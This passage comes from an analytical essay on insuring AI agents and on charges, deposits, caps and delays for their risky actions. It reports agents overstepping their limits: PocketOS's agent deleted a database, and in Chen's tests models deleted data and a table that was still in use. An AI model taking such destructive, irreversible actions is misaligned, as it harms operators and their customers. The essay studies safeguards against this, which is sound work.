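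### Can the industry build a larger market?

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers could offer individual firms billions of dollars of agent cover by 2030. They say that agent risk is largely unpriced and that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. They propose that insurers share the work of collecting incident data, modelling catastrophes, setting standards, agreeing on policy wording and testing agents.

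The largest policy limits would have to more than double every year to grow from $50 million to $1 billion in four years. A large firm can also reach $1 billion by combining policies of $50 million each from 20 insurers. But those insurers would all be exposed to the same agent, and probably to the same few models, so each would want to know how much their claims could rise together.

#### The case for sharing data

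Claims data help an insurer choose better customers than its competitors do, so each insurer has a reason to keep its data private. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool the data anyway, and their best precedent is anaesthesia. From the 1980s, American anaesthesiologists analysed confidential malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted those practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, patients' death rate fell tenfold, to 1 in 100,000. Monitoring equipment also improved over that period, so the claims data don't explain the whole decline, but they helped show which precautions were worth adopting.

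The researchers' evidence from cyber insurance is weaker. They compare the quarter of large cyber insurers that paid out the smallest share of premiums with the rest, and suggest that the gap reflects better selection of customers and more help with security. But because they sorted the insurers by that share, there would be a gap even if the best quarter had just been lucky. The evidence would be more convincing if the same insurers had the lowest shares year after year.

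#### Catastrophes

For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. AI developers would insure one another, which would give them a reason to check one another's safety. They also point to the US system for nuclear accidents, in which ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest.

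An AI mutual would probably have far fewer members to share a loss. If the three largest model providers formed one and a fault at one of them caused a catastrophe, only the other two could help pay. The government's layer might therefore have to start at a much smaller loss than it does for nuclear power, and taxpayers would bear more of the risk.

#### The case for excluding AI now

Kenneally and Lyons both consider exclusion a rational response to a risk that insurers can't yet price. Doyle says there has been "very limited claim activity to date," which may mean that the risk is small or that insurers have too little evidence to judge it.

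Testing an agent could also cost an insurer more than the premium. Suppose a proper technical test of the database agent costs $2,500, and the insurer repeats it every quarter. The tests would cost $10,000 a year, more than the $6,300 premium. An insurer could therefore reasonably exclude AI for small customers even if testing would let it price their agents accurately. Trout and colleagues accept that thorough checks are too laborious for many customers, and hope that automated tests and data from model providers will make the checks cheaper.

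They also accept that exclusions are prudent, and recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying model for now. But they object that exclusions leave businesses with a growing gap in their cover, and that an insurer that only excludes AI learns nothing about it. A small trial would be a reasonable middle course. An insurer that covered 100 of the database customers, all of whom reviewed their agents' actions, would expect about 1.2 losses a year, costing $360,000. That is too few losses to set a price, but the insurer would also see the customers' logs, including the harmful actions that reviewers caught. Premiums of $6,300 each would bring in $630,000 a year, leaving $270,000 after expected losses to cover expenses, testing and any losses above that level.

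Exclusion seems sound for now where an insurer can't afford to test its customers' agents, provided it tells customers clearly what cover they have lost. It is harder to justify in the long term, because insurers won't collect the evidence they need to start offering cover again.

### Do premiums reflect the risk of an action?

Today's premiums give deployers almost no information about the risk of particular actions. Insurers usually base them on revenue or headcount and set them for a year at a time. If the software company's agent goes from 1,000 unreviewed database updates a month to 10,000, the company's expected losses rise from $3,000 a month to $30,000. Under silent cover, the premium stays the same at least until renewal, and if the policy excludes AI, the premium doesn't reflect the agent's risk.

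Cyber insurers charge less for good security, but they mostly reward precautions that don't address agents' mistakes. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that in 329 (92%), no standard security control would have helped. Multi-factor login, for example, can confirm who is using an account, but not whether an agent with valid access is making a sensible change. Kenneally judged the incidents herself. Many didn't involve agents, so the share for agents alone could be quite different.

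Backups are an exception. Trout and colleagues list them among the precautions that can earn a discount on cyber insurance, and a working backup would have prevented most of the loss in the television case. The discount rewards a deployer for reducing the damage from a deletion, but it doesn't make the agent less likely to attempt one.

Affirmative policies can distinguish between agents, and a quarterly test can detect a change much sooner than an annual renewal. Trout and colleagues want to go further and have model providers send insurers data on how customers use their agents. They suggest measuring use by counting calls or tokens, but that would repeat the flaw in model pricing, because an agent uses more tokens to read a long file than to delete it. They also suggest tracking how often agents make payments or write to outside systems, which would be much more useful. The insurer would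 still have to ask the deployer whether anyone had tested the backups.

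## Limits, deposits and charges on the action itself

Insurers usually change premiums once a year, while an agent can act every few seconds. Four other measures apply to the action itself, before any loss occurs: a charge equal to the expected harm to outsiders, a deposit that the deployer loses if harm follows, a cap on the number or value of actions, and a delay during which someone can still undo the action.

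In the database example, a deployer who bears half the loss leaves other people with $1.50 of expected loss per unreviewed action. Charging the deployer $1.50 for each unreviewed action and 15 cents for each reviewed one would raise its cost per action to $3.05 without a review and $2.35 with one. The deployer would then review every action and turn down tasks worth less than $2.35. If the charge were $1.50 either way, the deployer would take on fewer tasks but still skip the reviews. A charge can also cover harms too small to sue over, such as a lost place on a gym's waiting list.

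A deposit pays victims faster and more reliably than a lawsuit, but a deployer can't post money it doesn't have. The firm with $150,000 in assets already stood to lose all of it in court, which is less than the $222,000 needed to make the review worthwhile. A richer firm could post $222,000, but if it could otherwise earn 10% a year on that money, the deposit would cost it $1,850 a month, nearly as much as the reviews.

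Cloud spending limits and the credit limits that brokers must enforce on their orders are both caps. Whoever sets a cap has to decide how large a loss to tolerate, but doesn't need to know how likely a mistake is.

A delay helps when people notice mistakes soon after they happen. In the earlier deletion example, where the backup sat beside the original, the expected loss was $51, of which $50 was for the data and $1 for the disruption. If a 48-hour delay let someone catch nine in ten mistakes before the data disappeared, the expected loss would fall to $6, at the cost of two days' storage. But a delay is little use for a stock trade, which may be worthless two days later.

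### A price or a limit?

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked whether a regulator should set a price and let firms choose the quantity, or set the quantity directly. If the regulator knew exactly what each unit was worth to the firms, either method could give the best result. Otherwise, a price leaves the quantity uncertain, while a fixed quantity can't adjust if the activity turns out to be worth more or less than expected.

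For agents, let *b* be how fast the value of the next action falls as deployers take more actions, and *k* how fast the harm from the next action rises. If *σ*² is the variance of the regulator's error about the value, the average advantage of a charge over a cap is

*σ*²(*b* − *k*) / 2*b*²

The charge is better if value falls faster than harm rises, and the cap is better if harm rises faster.

Suppose a regulator expects deployers to have 10,000 tasks a month that are worth more than $2 each after paying for computing. In a busy month every task is worth $1 more than expected, which lifts another 2,000 tasks above $2. In a quiet month every task is worth $1 less, and 2,000 tasks drop below $2. The regulator can charge $2 per action or cap actions at 10,000.

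The table compares two kinds of harm. In the first, every action causes $2 of expected harm. In the second, the first 8,000 actions are harmless, and then the harm from each additional action rises by $1 per thousand actions, reaching $2 at 10,000 actions and $4 at 12,000.

| Month | Actions with the charge | Actions with the cap | Gain from using the charge, steady harm | Gain from using the charge, rising harm |
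|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 12,000 | 10,000 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Quiet | 8,000 | 10,000 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |

In the busy month, the charge allows 2,000 more actions than the cap. These extra actions are worth $5,000 to the deployers, and they cause $4,000 of harm if the harm per action stays constant or $6,000 if it rises.

The uncertainty in Weitzman's formula is about what the tasks are worth. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't favour either a cap or a charge in his model, provided errors in estimating the two are unrelated. But a cap has another advantage when nobody knows the probability of harm. If the regulator thinks an agent destroys a $300,000 database once in 100,000 actions, and the whole loss falls on others, it will charge $3 per action. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the charge should be $30, and deployers will keep doing tasks worth $4 that cost other people an average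 of $30. A rule that agents may change only databases worth $5,000 or less without approval would keep the expected loss to 50 cents per action even at the higher rate.

Limits work better when each covers one type of action. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes. File edits and payments aren't, so a single limit on an agent's total actions would let it replace harmless edits with payments. *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) argues that either a price or a fixed quantity does better than letting firms save permits for later or borrow future ones. Saved permits could be dangerous with agents, because an agent could use a year's allowance of deletions in one afternoon.

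Weitzman's original model covers a single period, so it leaves out irreversibility. Baldursson et al. (2004) added irreversible choices to the comparison of taxes and quotas and reached essentially the same conclusions as a simpler model without them. For agents, irreversibility matters mainly because it makes mistakes more harmful, and it was the most important part of the risk score that Xu and colleagues use to decide when to intervene. Permanent deletions and large transfers can cause rare, large losses that are hard to price, so caps and delays seem to suit them best, while charges suit actions that do small, steady harm.

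### Spam and the failure to charge for it

Email is a well-studied example of a cheap action that burdens other people. In *The Economics of Spam* (2012), Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, counting people's time and spending on servers and filtering. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, so each dollar of their revenue cost other people about $100, compared with roughly $7 to $30 for car theft.

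The revenue estimate relied on studies by computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' operations. In one such study, *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich and colleagues took over part of a network of hijacked computers and tracked nearly 350 million messages advertising an online pharmacy. The messages led to 28 attempted purchases, worth about $2,700 in total.

Rao and Reiley's ratio compares American costs with worldwide revenue, so it would probably be higher if both figures covered the same area. But their cost estimate depends on how they valued the few seconds it takes to deal with each message.

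At the pharmacy's rate, a message earned less than a thousandth of a cent. A charge of a hundredth of a cent would have been about 13 times that, enough to end the business if spammers had paid it. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each message, so that sending it would take more computing. Goodmail later charged bulk senders up to a cent a message for assured delivery, but the company closed in 2011.

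No general charge on email was widely adopted, largely because one provider couldn't introduce it alone. A provider that refused unpaid mail would have lost messages its customers wanted. Much spam also came from hijacked computers, whose owners would have had to pay the charge. Filtering spread because each provider could adopt it independently and its customers benefited immediately.

A charge on agents' actions would be easier to collect than one on email, because deployers already pay model providers for every token. But most agent actions, unlike spam, do no harm, so a flat charge would fall mainly on useful work. A fair charge would have to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones, as a spam filter does with email.

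### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv is a free website where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. It announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, and called this a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

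That was a 4.4% increase in one month, while a doubling over two years implies an average of about 3% a month. One month isn't enough to show that the cap failed, since submissions might have risen even more without it. But the cap only limits how many papers each person can submit, so it can't hold down the total if most of the growth comes from researchers who post one or two papers each.

The harm here is the sum of many small ones, since each thin paper takes up only a little of a moderator's time. Weitzman's comparison would probably favour a charge, because the cap delays a productive researcher's third good paper but lets anyone post two thin ones. However, even a small fee would deter some researchers with little funding, so arXiv has a good reason to avoid one if it wants to keep access fair.

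### An insurer that posts the deposit

A deployer that can't afford a deposit could pay someone else to post it. *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) proposes that an insurer post a deposit for the agent in return for a premium. The agent's side may add a smaller deposit. A user who suffers a loss files a claim with a small bond. If the insurer refuses to pay, the user can post another bond, which the insurer must match. A verifier then decides the case, and the loser forfeits its bond.

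Hu and Chen prove that honest behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it alone, under three conditions:

- The insurer's deposit covers the user's loss.
- The agent's own deposit plus the value of its future business exceeds what it could gain by misbehaving.
- The user gains by pursuing a valid claim, which they write as 2*L* + *B* > *F*, where *L* is the loss, *B* the bond and *F* the verifier's fee.

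The last condition seems to count the loss twice, because compensation only returns what the user lost. A safer test would be *L* + *B* > *F*. With a $20 loss, a $20 bond and a $50 fee, a claim passes the paper's test, but the user would do better to drop it.

The proof covers agents that misbehave for gain. PocketOS's agent gained nothing by deleting the database, so the risk of losing a deposit might not have stopped it. Preventing accidents requires someone to pay for precautions, and in this design that is mainly the insurer, which has its own money at risk and can inspect the agent's private logs. Hu and Chen report no experiment and assume that the insurer can always pay and the verifier never makes a mistake.

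*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which an agent's provider makes specific promises, such as that the agent will email only people on a list, and posts a deposit. A program then checks the agent's recorded tool calls against the promises. On three sets of test tasks, the program detected 63.6% of the runs that contained violations, and 79.8% when the researchers had some of the agents record more, such as what the user had approved. But the improved version also flagged 7.4% of the runs without violations. In one false alarm, an agent had emailed hotel details to the user's wife, as requested, at an address that wasn't on the list.

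False alarms matter more when violations are rare. If 1 session in 1,000 contained a violation, and users filed every claim the program would approve, then in every 1,000 sessions the provider would pay out for about 74 harmless ones and, on average, less than one real violation.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a deposit to cover only the loss that remains after the operator has tried to restore the data. In synthetic tests, this cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with recovery alone, and an ordinary escrow account with the same payout rule did equally well. A deposit ten times the maximum payout covered eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen, so a fault in a shared model could cause enough failures at once to exhaust it. The design excludes data leaks and irreversible transfers,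 because nobody can reliably undo them or limit the harm in advance.

### A budget for risky actions

In *Insuring Every Action*, Hao-Hsuan Chen (2026) combines a price with a cap. The design sorts actions into seven classes. Reading data, adding a record and making a payment below a set limit use none of the agent's risk budget. Changing a record, destroying data, making a larger payment and making a commitment to an outside party all use some of it.

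Before one of these actions, the software estimates a reserve meant to cover the extra harm the action could do compared with a safe substitute. If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the agent can go ahead. Otherwise the software uses the substitute, such as previewing the change, logging the proposed deletion or drafting the payment for a person to approve. The reserve stays spent even if nothing goes wrong, and a companion theory paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), describes it as a toll.

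The budget agents needed to use half of their risk-weighted authority varied 22-fold across four settings, from 289 units for customer refunds to 6,457 for a database. In the database setting, Chen replayed 360 series of actions proposed by three models. Raising the budget by 4%, from 6,250 to 6,500, increased the share of runs in which agents destroyed data from zero to 53%, and the average loss from $227 to $947. A small error in setting the budget can therefore remove most of the protection.

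The budget also doesn't determine whether an action is sensible. In a small live test, one task was to remove a table that looked unused but wasn't. A budget of 500 prevented the deletion every time because it was too small to cover it, but a simple ban would have done the same. With a budget of 6,500, two of the three models deleted the table in all five runs, and the third deleted it in two of five.

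The loss figures come from an assumed loss model. Chen also proves that total reserves will cover total losses with high probability, provided each reserve is large enough to begin with. The proof gives no method for estimating the harm from an action nobody has seen before.

### Holding the fee and insuring the money

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's fee from the money it handles. The fee stays in escrow, an account that neither side controls, until someone has checked the work. If the agent must handle the user's money before anyone can check the result, the user can buy protection from an underwriter. The underwriter sets a premium and may require the agent's provider to post collateral. If a covered failure occurs, the loss comes out of the collateral first and the underwriter covers the rest. A user can also proceed without cover by explicitly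 accepting the risk.

The researchers simulated 5,000 transactions with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter charged only the expected loss, users' losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. When it charged twice that, users bought cover for only 12.6% of transactions, down from 44.6%, and their losses fell by 24%. These reductions exclude the premiums users paid, so the net benefit was smaller. Some of the reduction came from risky transactions that didn't go ahead because a provider refused to post collateral.

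When the underwriter missed every risky transaction, cover became so cheap that users chose it 82% of the time. This uptake made the system look more successful, but the underwriter finished 67,483 in debt. Hua, Peng and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is modelling the risk, not settling the payments.

### When harmless steps add up

All three designs depend on someone estimating the risk beforehand. The amount at stake is easiest to see for a payment, because the call includes the sum. The harm from a deletion depends on the backups and on which system receives the command. PocketOS's agent was wrong about which system would receive its command.

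Even accurate estimates for individual steps can miss the total. An agent that misreads a refund policy and wrongly pays 1,000 customers $10 each stays within a limit of $50 per refund but costs the firm $10,000. A $500 daily limit on all refunds would stop the agent after 50 customers, but on an ordinary day it would also delay the 51st customer with a valid claim. Chen's stress tests revealed a similar weakness. The revised design adds up related payments and reserves the full amount before the first one goes ahead.

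Other harms are not the sum of what each action would cause alone. Deleting a backup does almost no harm while the original exists, and deleting the original may cause only a disruption while the backup exists. An agent that does both destroys the data. If the data are worth $500,000, the second deletion causes nearly the whole loss, whichever copy it removes. The charge for a deletion therefore has to depend on what the agent, or anyone else, has already done.

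A limit on the result can be simpler than a price on each step. A rule that at least one tested copy must always remain would block the second deletion, whichever copy was deleted first, and nobody would have to estimate a probability. Amazon's revised server tool similarly blocks any removal that would take a system below the capacity it needs. Someone still has to identify the dangerous results in advance, but a delay before an action becomes permanent can help with those they miss. PocketOS's customers discovered the morning after the deletion that their bookings were missing, well within the 48 hours Railway now allows for undoing a deletion.
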